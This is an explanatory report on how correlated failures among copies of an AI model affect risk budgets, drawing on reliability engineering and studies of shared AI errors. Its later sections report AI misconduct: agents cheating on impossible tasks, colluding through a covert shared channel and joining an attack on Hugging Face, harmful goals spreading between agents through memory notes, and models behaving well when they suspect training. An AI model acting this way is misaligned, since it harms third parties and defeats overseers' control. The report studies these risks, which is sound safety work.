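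So the forum argument is valid for a single model version if training permanently settles whether that version is safe, but not if a sound version can still go wrong. One commenter imagined a system with perfectly good values that misbehaves on 1% of possible questions. Failures on different questions are nearly independent, so the risk compounds, and after 100 questions the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The post's author also gives a lot of weight to a model in which a system has a roughly constant risk of becoming dangerous each second it runs. Another commenter replied that people should instead estimate the chance that the system ever becomes dangerous, because they have better intuitions about that than about risk per second. But a risk per second is useful to a developer that plans to run a system only for a limited time.

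The argument also fails when a developer releases new versions, because each training run could produce a flawed one. A developer that releases 20 versions over five years, each with an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw, has a 64% chance of releasing at least one with such a flaw. The true figure would probably be lower, because a developer that uses similar methods each time will tend to get all its versions right or all of them wrong.

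Even where the flaw is the only danger, the number of copies matters if a flawed copy seldom fails. In the table above, the risk rises a hundredfold between one copy and 1,000 before it levels off. The model also assumes that copies of a flawed version fail independently, which won't be true if, for example, thousands of them read the same malicious web page. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which small departures from independence between a program's successive runs significantly affected cautious reliability estimates.

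Even if the argument is correct, a 5% chance of catastrophe that never grows is still 50 times the budget in the running example.

### Harms that need one failure and harms that need many

Correlation made the deployment of 100,000 copies look safer because one failure was enough to cause the harm. Other catastrophes, such as the simultaneous cyberattacks that Clymer and colleagues describe, need several copies to fail in the same period, and correlation makes those more likely. Here are the same two deployments, with a one-in-100,000 failure probability for each copy.

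| Copies that must fail to cause the harm | Chance of harm, independent copies | Chance of harm, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| 500 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

A shared flaw is less dangerous than independent failures if five or fewer failures are enough to cause a catastrophe, and more dangerous if it takes six or more. When copies fail independently, the chance of catastrophe drops steeply as the number of failures required rises. With a shared flaw, it stays at 0.1%, because a flawed version produces about 1,000 failures at once. A developer therefore needs to know how many failures a catastrophe requires before judging whether correlation helps or hurts.

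Safeguards are the most important case of harm that needs many failures, since developers add a second safeguard so that one failure won't be enough to cause harm. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, and harm occurs only when they all fail, the chance of harm is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that they always fail together, the chance is 10%, which is worse than the 1% for the single technique.

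Failures that are only partly correlated can still make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose a condition with a 1% probability disables all ten techniques, which otherwise fail independently, and each technique's overall failure rate is still 10%. The chance of harm is then almost exactly 1%, which is 100 million times the figure for fully independent failures, even though 90% of each technique's failures have nothing to do with the shared condition.

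Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer an AI safety technique that fails under different conditions from the rest, even if it fails more often than one that fails together with the others. They also examined seven safety techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively found that many of the conditions apply to several techniques.

Using different models as safeguards may not make their failures independent. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers that approve an action when two of them agree. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe decision in 97.3% of cases. Swapping in differently labelled models lowered this only to 96.8%, but giving the reviewers separate sources of evidence lowered it to 6.7%. The researchers programmed these dependencies into the simulation, so the numbers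 illustrate the logic and don't measure real reviewers. However, real models from different providers do pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

### The beta factor

Engineers in older industries rarely know every cause that might disable two components at once. Many of them use a single number to cover the causes they can't list. K. N. Fleming introduced this *beta-factor model* in 1975, and it may still be the most common approach across industries, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides. The model splits a component's failure rate *λ* into two parts:

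*λ* = (1 − *β*)*λ* + *βλ*

The first part covers failures that affect one component, and the second covers failures from a common cause. *β* is therefore the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. The model assumes that such a cause makes every component in the group fail.

For example, suppose that a pair of safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and harm occurs only if both fail. If they were independent, they would both fail one time in 10,000. With *β* at 10%, the chance is

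(0.9 × 1%)<sup>2</sup> + 0.1 × 1% = 0.0081% + 0.1% ≈ 0.11%

which is about 11 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause. A third safeguard of the same kind would only reduce the total from 0.108% to 0.100%, because the common cause would disable that one too.

Engineers choose *β* using expert judgement, checklists or records of past failures. The international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as how far apart the components are and how well the staff are trained. The checklist gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices that carry out the decisions. Critics say that many of the questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores.

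Nuclear engineers have better data on these failures than most. They now mainly use a refinement with separate *alpha factors* for the probability that a failure involves exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a value of about 1% for pairs of motor-driven pumps, meaning that when one pump fails to start, the other fails with it about one time in a hundred. But these events are becoming too rare to support good estimates. The American database contains 164 common-cause failures of all kinds for 1997–2001 and 13 for 2017–2020.

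An AI developer shouldn't borrow these values. Rausand and Lundteigen list the properties that expose components to a common cause of failure, including shared design, software, procedures and environment. Two pumps in a power station may share a few of these, whereas copies of a model version share design and software by definition, and often the rest as well.

The assumption that a common cause disables everything is also too crude for a large deployment. In the shared-flaw example, all 100,000 copies have the flaw but only 1,000 fail. The *binomial failure rate model*, which W. E. Vesely proposed in 1977, allows for such partial failures. It assumes that shocks strike the whole group at random, and that each component fails with a fixed probability at each shock, independently of the others. The shared-flaw model has the same structure, except that shocks can recur, while the presence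 of a flaw is settled once, in training.

In one of Rausand and Lundteigen's examples, a safety system works as long as one of its three components does. A shock has a 20% chance of disabling each component, so it disables all three less than 1% of the time. Shocks still account for about 94% of the probability that the system doesn't work when needed. The drawback is that the engineer has to know how often shocks occur, including those that do no damage. For an AI deployment, that would mean recording every misleading document that could have fooled the copies, even if it fooled none of them.

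### Two reactors on one site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recently applied similar reasoning to whole reactors. Analysts had traditionally assessed one reactor at a time, but interest in accidents involving several reactors grew after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes the commission's study of two nearly identical reactors on the same site.

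A conventional analysis lists the combinations of events that would damage a reactor's core and estimates how often each occurs. For each combination, the study then calculates how often it would damage both cores:

*F*<sub>both</sub> = *F*<sub>one</sub> × *s* × [*c* + *p* − *cp*]

*F*<sub>one</sub> is how often the combination damages one reactor. *s* is the frequency of initiating events, such as a power cut, that strike both reactors, divided by the frequency of those that strike the first. The coupling factor *c* is the probability that the second reactor suffers the same failure as the first, and *p* is the probability that a reactor's core is damaged after an initiating event. The expression in brackets is the chance that the second core is damaged too, either through the shared cause or independently. Subtracting *cp* avoids double-counting cases where both apply.

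As a made-up example, suppose a combination damages one reactor once in a million years, its initiating event always strikes both reactors, and *p* is one in 1,000. The combination would then damage both reactors about once in five million years with a coupling factor of 0.2, compared with once in a billion years with no coupling.

The team had too little data to measure the coupling factors, so it chose cautious values. It used 0.2 for most common-cause failures. It used 1.0 for very large groups of identical components and for certain operator actions, such as restoring power from outside the plant. A factor of 1.0 means that the second reactor always suffers the same failure. The team also assumed full correlation for much of the earthquake damage.

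The study estimates that both cores would suffer damage 1.3 times in 100,000 years of operation, compared with 12.5 times for a single reactor. The double accidents have these causes:

| Initiating event | Share of double accidents |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 53% |
| Loss of service water (used for cooling) | 25% |
| Loss of outside power | 14% |
| Wind | 6% |
| Selected fires | 2% |

In these figures, correlation raises the chance of damage to both reactors and lowers the chance of damage to at least one. If the reactors were independent, the chance of damage to both in the same year would be the square of the single-reactor figure, about 1.6 in 100 million. The study's estimate is roughly 800 times higher. The chance of damage to at least one reactor is about 5% lower than the sum of the two separate risks, because the sum counts every double accident twice.

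The most common initiating events contribute little to the risk of double accidents. Failures of the power grid are almost 180 times as frequent as losses of service water, but they cause only a third as many double accidents. Earthquakes in the two strongest categories are extremely rare but nearly always damage both cores. An AI developer's records may be misleading for the same reason. The errors that copies make every day mostly come from common, mild causes, so the developer may learn little from them about the rare cause that would affect thousands of copies.

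A coupling factor of 1.0 was cautious because the study concerned accidents at both reactors. For a harm that one AI copy can cause, it would be the most optimistic choice, since copies that always fail together are no riskier than a single copy. An engineer without data should assume that failures never overlap if one failure is enough to cause the harm, and that they overlap as much as possible if the harm requires many failures.

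### Failures that count as one

The FAA's guidance is stricter, treating any set of failures as a single failure unless the aircraft manufacturer can show that they are independent. Designers must assume that a single failure will happen, "regardless of its probability", so the ban on catastrophic single failures applies to the whole set.

There are narrow exceptions. A manufacturer may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, but it may not use probabilities to argue this. The FAA may also accept a single failure that would be catastrophic only in conditions that are extremely remote.

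Suppose an AI developer has three copies of the same model version check every command before it reaches an important server. Each copy misses 1% of dangerous commands, so if their misses were independent, all three would miss only one dangerous command in a million. Under the aviation rule, the three misses count as one failure until the developer shows that they are independent, which will be hard because the copies have identical weights. Until then, the developer must assume that all three copies will approve a dangerous command, and must design the rest of the system to prevent that from causing a catastrophe. It might add a simple program that blocks certain commands outright, or deny the copies access to servers where a mistake could be catastrophic.

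The FAA also requires that no common cause can defeat both a component and whatever contains its failure. Its examples include design and manufacturing errors, and a training flaw seems to belong with these. A fourth copy of the same model would therefore be a poor way to contain the other copies' failures.

By this standard, a shared flaw that could cause a catastrophe would be unacceptable even if the developer reduced *q* from 0.1% to one in a billion. That may be too strict for AI. Aircraft designers can run separate hydraulic lines through different parts of a plane, but an AI developer may have no independent way to check work that only its best model can do. If so, the standard would force the developer to give up some valuable uses. But nobody knows how to measure *q* to one part in a billion, and the safety of a system that can survive a flawed version doesn't depend on that estimate.

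The rule is easiest to defend as a check on calculations that multiply small probabilities together. Dung and Mai get their figure of one in ten billion by assuming that the ten techniques, which each fail 10% of the time, fail independently. Without evidence of independence, the developer can infer only that all ten will fail together at most 10% of the time.

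## How often do copies of the same model fail together?

A developer needs evidence to treat its copies' failures as independent. Researchers have begun to collect some by recording when AI models make the same mistakes. They often report a correlation, which is 0 when two copies' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. Published values range from about 0 to above 0.9, largely because the studies compare different things.

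### The same input or different inputs

A researcher can give one model the same input many times, give one model many different inputs, or give several models the same input. In a large deployment, copies of one model mostly work on different inputs. For example, one copy may edit a contract while another fixes a bug. Some inputs overlap, because thousands of copies may read the same web page or use the same faulty software library. Comparisons between different models matter when a developer has one model check another's work or divides tasks among several models.

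How often copies of a model fail together depends heavily on the inputs they receive. Suppose, for example, that 1% of inputs are hard for a model, which fails on 90% of its attempts at them and never fails on the rest. A copy that receives a random input then fails 0.9% of the time. If two copies receive the same random input, both fail 0.81% of the time, and their failures have a correlation of about 0.9. If each receives its own random input, both fail only 0.0081% of the time, a hundredth as often, and the correlation is zero. The correlation is also zero among copies that all receive the same hard input, because each then independently has a 90% chance of failing.

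This is the shared-flaw model with a hard input in place of a flawed model version, except that a hard input affects only the copies that receive it rather than every copy in the deployment.

### An experiment with Fermi problems

Real models behave much like the example. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 529 Fermi problems to 15 models with freely available weights. Fermi problems ask for a quantity that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the guests at a conference drank. The study collected 2.51 million answers, or about 350 from each model on each problem. It measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of +2.

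They then split each error into three parts:

error = *μ* + *c* + *u*

Here *μ* is the model's average error over all problems, *c* is the extra error the model tends to make on this particular problem, and *u* is the random variation in a single answer. Every answer a model gives to one problem has the same *μ* and *c*.

Across all the problems, the errors in two answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.906 when both answers came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. When the researchers held the problem fixed and looked only at the random variation, the correlation between answers from the same model was between −0.010 and +0.032. The copies therefore failed together because they shared the same problem, not because they influenced one another. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) also separates the dependence between repeated runs on one problem from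 the correlation that arises because some problems are harder than others.

Averaging many copies' answers removes only the random part of their error, so teams of 30 copies had a median error just 1.7% below that of a single copy. If the copies' errors had been unbiased on each problem, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79%.

Copies that work on different problems share only *μ*, which was a small part of the error in this study. Removing each model's overall bias reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 2.7%, so ordinary mistakes by copies doing unrelated tasks may be close to independent.

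There are two reasons for caution. First, copies often share more than their weights, such as the standing instructions a developer gives to all of them. Fortuna and Bertalanič used two wordings of their instructions, and for one model the errors of copies from the same run had a correlation of up to 0.65, even after the researchers subtracted the average error on each problem. Second, each model in the study was fixed and had a measurable bias. Such an experiment can't detect the correlation that a developer faces when it doesn't know whether training has produced a flawed version. To measure that correlation, the developer would have to train many versions and see how often a whole version turned out badly.

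The models were also fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and ran with their extended reasoning switched off. The study did not test frontier models.

### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

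Even models with little in common may agree on a wrong answer if it attracts nearly every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* corrects for this. Each of its 38 models answered every available question five times. The researchers estimated how often two models would agree by chance, given their error rates and how popular each wrong answer was among all the other models. They scored the excess agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs whose writing was most alike scored 0.167 and the least alike scored 0.086, so choosing dissimilar models roughly halved the excess but didn't remove it.

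Correlation reduces the value of a second opinion. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent members that would be worth as much as a group of *n* members whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

This never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however large the group. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *SynthAVE* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) apply similar calculations to panels of AI models that judge other models' work.

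| Group | Members | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|
| One model answering Fermi problems (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 30 | 1.1 |
| Different models answering Fermi problems (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 30 | 1.7 |
| Judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 2.2 |
| Judges in *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |
| Judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 |

All nine judges in the smallest panel were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such item in the whole test. In the panel of ten, judges still shared errors when they came from different model families or were trained with different random seeds. This is a reason to doubt that each new model version has an independent chance of being sound.

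Human errors are also correlated, but apparently less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

### What a mixed fleet would gain

Software engineers have long tried to make systems more reliable by combining different programs. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs for the same task, and the system takes a majority vote on each output. The method works best if the programs fail independently, but in a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs by 27 people failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

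Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used agents built on models from several companies to write 48 programs that passed an initial screening, then ran each program on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

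Voting eliminated about two-thirds of the failures. But if failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed in fewer than one case in a million on average, so the real groups failed nearly 300 times as often. The 300-fold gap is more relevant to a risk budget, because the budget limits the failures that remain.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of diversity in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. On ordinary tests, about 66% of the pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, 72% did.

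Majority voting among five solutions raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. The researchers also examined about 650 faulty solutions by hand. For one problem, 34 of them showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of these patterns came from the same mistake in reasoning. Failures that look different may therefore have a common cause.

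*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a review of AI systems that write, defend and test software, cites both experiments and concludes that mixing models is worthwhile but falls far short of making their failures independent. Ghanem warns against treating different company names as evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same underlying model. Ghanem instead proposes a direct test, in which a developer measures how often the checking model misses flaws produced by the writing model, then divides this by how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the models share blind spots. The developer should repeat the test whenever it updates either model.

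A mixture of models can also be worse than its best member. In an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, the most reliable pair of models reached 97%, but the stronger of the two reached 98% alone. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures, and none significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model.

It isn't clear whether this will get easier as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models agree more on their errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlap less with those of other models. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the disagreement between these findings. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer, and the researcher will record a shared error.

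These experiments had several models do the same task. A developer could instead divide different tasks among several models, but then diversity has a drawback. In the earlier deployment of 100,000 copies, a version has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and each copy of a flawed version has a 1% chance of failing. The table compares that deployment with five versions running 20,000 copies each. The last column applies the beta-factor model to the five versions, with an illustrative *β* of 10%, because nobody has measured *β* for model versions.

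| | One version | Five versions, independent flaws | Five versions, a tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.46% |
| Chance of 500 or more failures | 0.1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

If one failure is enough to cause the catastrophe, the mixed fleet is almost five times as dangerous, because the developer has five chances to release a flawed version. If the catastrophe takes 500 failures, the mixed fleet is safer, but the shared tenth reduces the improvement from a factor of 100,000 to a factor of ten.

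### From wrong answers to rare misconduct

A risk budget covers rare and severe failures, whereas these studies count wrong estimates, wrong exam answers and faulty programs, which are common. In the Fermi study, the models were off by more than a factor of 100 in 30–63% of their answers.

A developer can't apply that study's correlation of 0.906 to sabotage. The number is specific to the models and problems tested. On 15 questions about counting objects in containers, the correlation was 0.733 within one model, down from 0.906, and 0.368 between models, down from 0.591. Misconduct may also have a different kind of common cause than ordinary errors. If training gave a model a harmful goal that it acts on only when it has access to a bank's payment system, its copies could make nearly independent errors in everyday work and still all misbehave when they get that access.

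The correlation could also be lower, for example if misconduct required an unusual sequence of events within one long task. The stronger overlap on edge cases slightly suggests that rare conditions make failures more alike. But those edge cases were extreme inputs to well-defined puzzles, so they are weak evidence about how a model behaves when it could do serious harm.

### Copies that influence one another

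Copies that begin with independent errors can lose that independence by reading each other's output. In the Fermi study, the copies answered once, then saw their teammates' answers and revised their own twice. In teams of five, disagreement fell by 93%, but the error that each model tended to make on each problem hardly changed. The consistency of the final answers was therefore a poor guide to their accuracy.

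Behaviour can spread in a similar way. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) describes models that became more anti-social after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that lead an AI agent to pass them on. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief to promote, such as devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. Some of the other agents adopted the belief and wrote it into their memory files. Harmful beliefs spread less readily than harmless ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited.

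Memory also lets a failure pass between copies that never run at the same time. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, gave an agent a harmful aim it had no means to carry out, then let it write notes for later sessions. A second agent, which had the means but was given normal instructions and an unrelated task, read the notes. Across 11 models and 20 scenarios, the second agent took the harmful action in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal, and in 18% when those instructions described only what the first agent cared about.

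In a further comparison, having another model screen the notes reduced successful transfers from 71% of runs to 34%. Removing the memory tool reduced them only to 11%, because some agents left their notes in ordinary files instead. Weaker models could also pass goals to more capable ones, so replacing a model version may not remove a problem that the old version left in shared files. The researchers planted the original aim, so these percentages measure how often a harmful aim spreads once an agent has it, not how often agents acquire one.

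If each failing copy causes *m* others to fail on average, and *m* is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − *m*) failures in total, which is two if *m* is 0.5 and ten if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is above 1, failures can keep multiplying until no copies are left to reach. Restricting which copies can send messages to each other should lower *m*. In the coding experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, beliefs spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other agent.

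Serious misconduct has already spread among copies outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a shared channel and used it to exchange messages. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for ways to cheat. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents in an earlier test, which began in May, had also left notes for one another in a shared software repository, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

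The great majority of the agents that OpenAI started in July never used the channel. Of the 533 that were active on it during the attack, more than 90% joined in, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single research model, with the same weights, similar tasks and access to each other's messages. The investigation can't separate these effects, and one incident doesn't show how often such attacks will happen. But a developer that estimated this model's failure rate by running copies in complete isolation would have left out the messages that drew hundreds of them into the attack.

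## Should the budget limit expected harm or the worst case?

The budget in the running example limits the chance of a catastrophe. Most harms from AI systems are smaller and more frequent, such as a wrong refund or bad advice, and a developer with 100,000 copies can't prevent every one of them. For these it makes more sense to limit *expected harm*, which is the average harm of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Banerjee and Raju define AI risk as the expected size of the harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period.

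### The expected-harm rule

Suppose that each of *N* copies has a probability *p* of failing during the year, and that each failure does an amount of harm *h*. If *H* is the most expected harm the developer will accept, the rule is

*N* × *p* × *h* ≤ *H*

so the target for each copy is *p* ≤ *H*/(*Nh*). With 100,000 copies, $10,000 of harm per failure and a limit of $100 million a year, each copy may have up to a 10% chance of failing.

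*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to people who misuse AI. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a successful attack does. It then adds up the results and subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI.

Correlation between copies doesn't affect the total as long as the harms simply add up. Let *X*<sub>*i*</sub> be the harm that copy *i* causes, and let P(*ω*) be the probability of a particular outcome *ω* for the whole year. The expected total is

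Σ<sub>*ω*</sub> P(*ω*) × [*X*<sub>1</sub>(*ω*) + … + *X*<sub>*N*</sub>(*ω*)]

Adding the same terms one copy at a time gives the expected harm from copy 1, plus the expected harm from copy 2, and so on. The order of addition doesn't change the sum, so this holds however the failures are related. This property, called *linearity of expectation*, is why the independent and shared-flaw deployments described earlier both averaged one failure a year.

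The proof does not hold if simultaneous failures do more damage than the same failures would separately. Primatech's *understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012), a guide from an industrial safety consultancy, gives the example of a plant that loses ten pumps at once. The loss may exceed the cost of ten new pumps because the failures also affect the rest of the process.

Suppose ten AI copies each control one pump, and each has a 1% chance of stopping it. The damage grows with the square of the number of pumps stopped, from $1 million for one to $4 million for two and $100 million for all ten. If the copies fail independently, the expected damage is about $109,000. If they always fail together, it is $1 million. Multiplying ten copies by 1% and $1 million gives $100,000, which is close in the first case but ten times too low in the second. The developer can still use expected harm, but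 has to average it over outcomes for the whole group, which requires knowing how the failures are related.

The error can also go the other way. If two copies leak the same customer database, the second leak adds little to the harm from the first.

### A harm that researchers have counted

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a harm that suits the expected-harm rule well. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer website from a week in December 2025, looking for any that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest.

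The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. It appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Anthropic's summary of the study, *disempowerment patterns*, reports severe cases of users handing over their moral judgements in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and their decisions in about 1 in 6,000.

For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 76,000 have severe potential to distort reality. That is almost one per second, so a limit on the chance of even one such conversation would be useless. A limit on the expected number gives the developer a usable target. If the developer accepted 10,000 a day, that target would be 1 in 10,000 conversations, and it would have to cut the current rate by a factor of 7.6. It would probably start with conversations about relationships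 and lifestyle, about 8% of which had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% for software development.

These rates measure the potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to mention it. The study doesn't estimate *h*, the harm per case, which could range from an awkward text message to a ruined relationship.

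Even so, the total harm is mostly the sum of the harms to individual users, and these happen often enough to measure. The 95% confidence interval for distorted beliefs runs only from 0.045% to 0.052%. The sum would be misleading mainly if one model version gave millions of people the same false belief at once, for example just before an election.

### What "worst case" can mean

People who want to limit the worst case may mean any of three things. They may want to limit the chance of even one catastrophe, which is 0.1% in the running example. That requires a line between a catastrophe and an ordinary bad result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, draw it using two reference values. The first is how well things would go if nobody deployed the AI agent. The second, typically far worse, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to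 do with what people want. In their examples, an agent that performs catastrophically undoes benefits people already had, whereas a disappointing one adds less than it could have. But once an event crosses the line, its severity makes no difference to this kind of limit. If the line is 1,000 deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as one that kills a billion.

Others want to limit the size of the loss in the worst outcomes. *Value at risk* at the 99% level is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) credits it to a paper by Rockafellar and Uryasev from 2000. For a loss *L* and a level *β*, such as 0.99, the formula is

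CVaR = the minimum over *η* of { *η* + E[max(0, *L* − *η*)] ÷ (1 − *β*) }

The minimum occurs when *η* equals the value at risk, as *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) explains. CVaR is therefore the value at risk plus the average amount by which the worst outcomes exceed it.

Suppose a deployment has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss and otherwise causes none. Its expected loss is $10 million. Its value at risk at the 99% level is zero, because there is a 99.9% chance of no loss, so value at risk can leave out a catastrophe completely. CVaR, the average loss in the worst outcomes, depends heavily on the chosen level. At the 99% level it is $1 billion, because a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes involve the $10 billion loss, and at the 99.9% level it is $10 billion.

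Safety regulators often use a *frequency-severity curve*, also called an FN curve. For each number of deaths *n*, it shows the yearly probability of an accident that kills at least that many people. The regulator draws a limit line and expects the curve to stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the usual formula for the line as *C*/*n*<sup>*α*</sup>, where *C* sets its height and *α* its steepness. If *α* is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that every point on such a line has the same product of probability and deaths. If *α* is 2, the accident must be 100 times less likely, which reflects a particular aversion to large accidents. The Dutch line for hazardous industrial sites has an *α* of 2 and a *C* of one in 1,000, so an accident with 1,000 deaths may have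 a yearly probability of at most one in a billion. Koessler and colleagues find that, for deaths, regulators use sets of paired probabilities and severities much more often than a single expected value.

The Dutch line matches a limit that advisers proposed for the whole country and then divided among sites. The national rule adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths a year, and requires the total to stay below a fixed number *D*. (A standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from their average.) For rare, large accidents the expected number is small enough to ignore. If *M* independent sites each have a probability *p* of an accident that kills *n* people, the standard deviation of the national total is about *n*√(*Mp*), so the rule becomes

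3*n*√(*Mp*) ≤ *D*, or *p* ≤ (*D*<sup>2</sup>/9*M*) ÷ *n*<sup>2</sup>

With 1,000 sites and a *D* of 3, this gives the Dutch line. Each site's share is inversely proportional to the number of sites, as in the *B*/*N* rule, but this rule also assumes that accidents at different sites are independent. If accidents always struck all the sites together, the standard deviation would be *nM*√*p*, and each site's limit would have to be 1,000 times stricter.

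The remaining meaning of "worst case" is what happens when someone chooses the moment of failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm. Users with more resources than the developer's testers had might search for a request that leads to such a suggestion. The assistant might also have harmful aims of its own and behave well whenever it suspects it is in training.

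An average failure rate is a poor guide to this kind of risk. Suppose the copies in the running example perform 100 million tasks a year and fail on one in 100,000, or 1,000 tasks. Suppose also that 1,000 of the 100 million tasks give them an opportunity to cause a catastrophe. If failures are random, there is about a 1% chance that at least one falls on a dangerous task. If the copies instead fail on exactly the dangerous tasks, all 1,000 go wrong at the same average failure rate.

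### Two deployments with the same expected harm

Two hypothetical deployments each have 100,000 copies, and each copy can fail at most once a year. In the first, the copies handle refunds, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of making an error that costs $10,000. In the second, the copies help run a power grid, and each has an independent one-in-10-million chance per year of causing a $10 billion blackout.

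Both deployments have an expected harm of $100 million a year. The refund deployment almost always loses between $97 million and $103 million a year. The grid deployment has a 99% chance of losing nothing each year and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. The table shows the yearly target for each copy under three possible rules.

| Rule | Refund copies | Grid copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm of at most $100 million a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
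| At most a 0.1% chance of even one failure | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes of at most $1 billion | No limit | 1 in 100 million |

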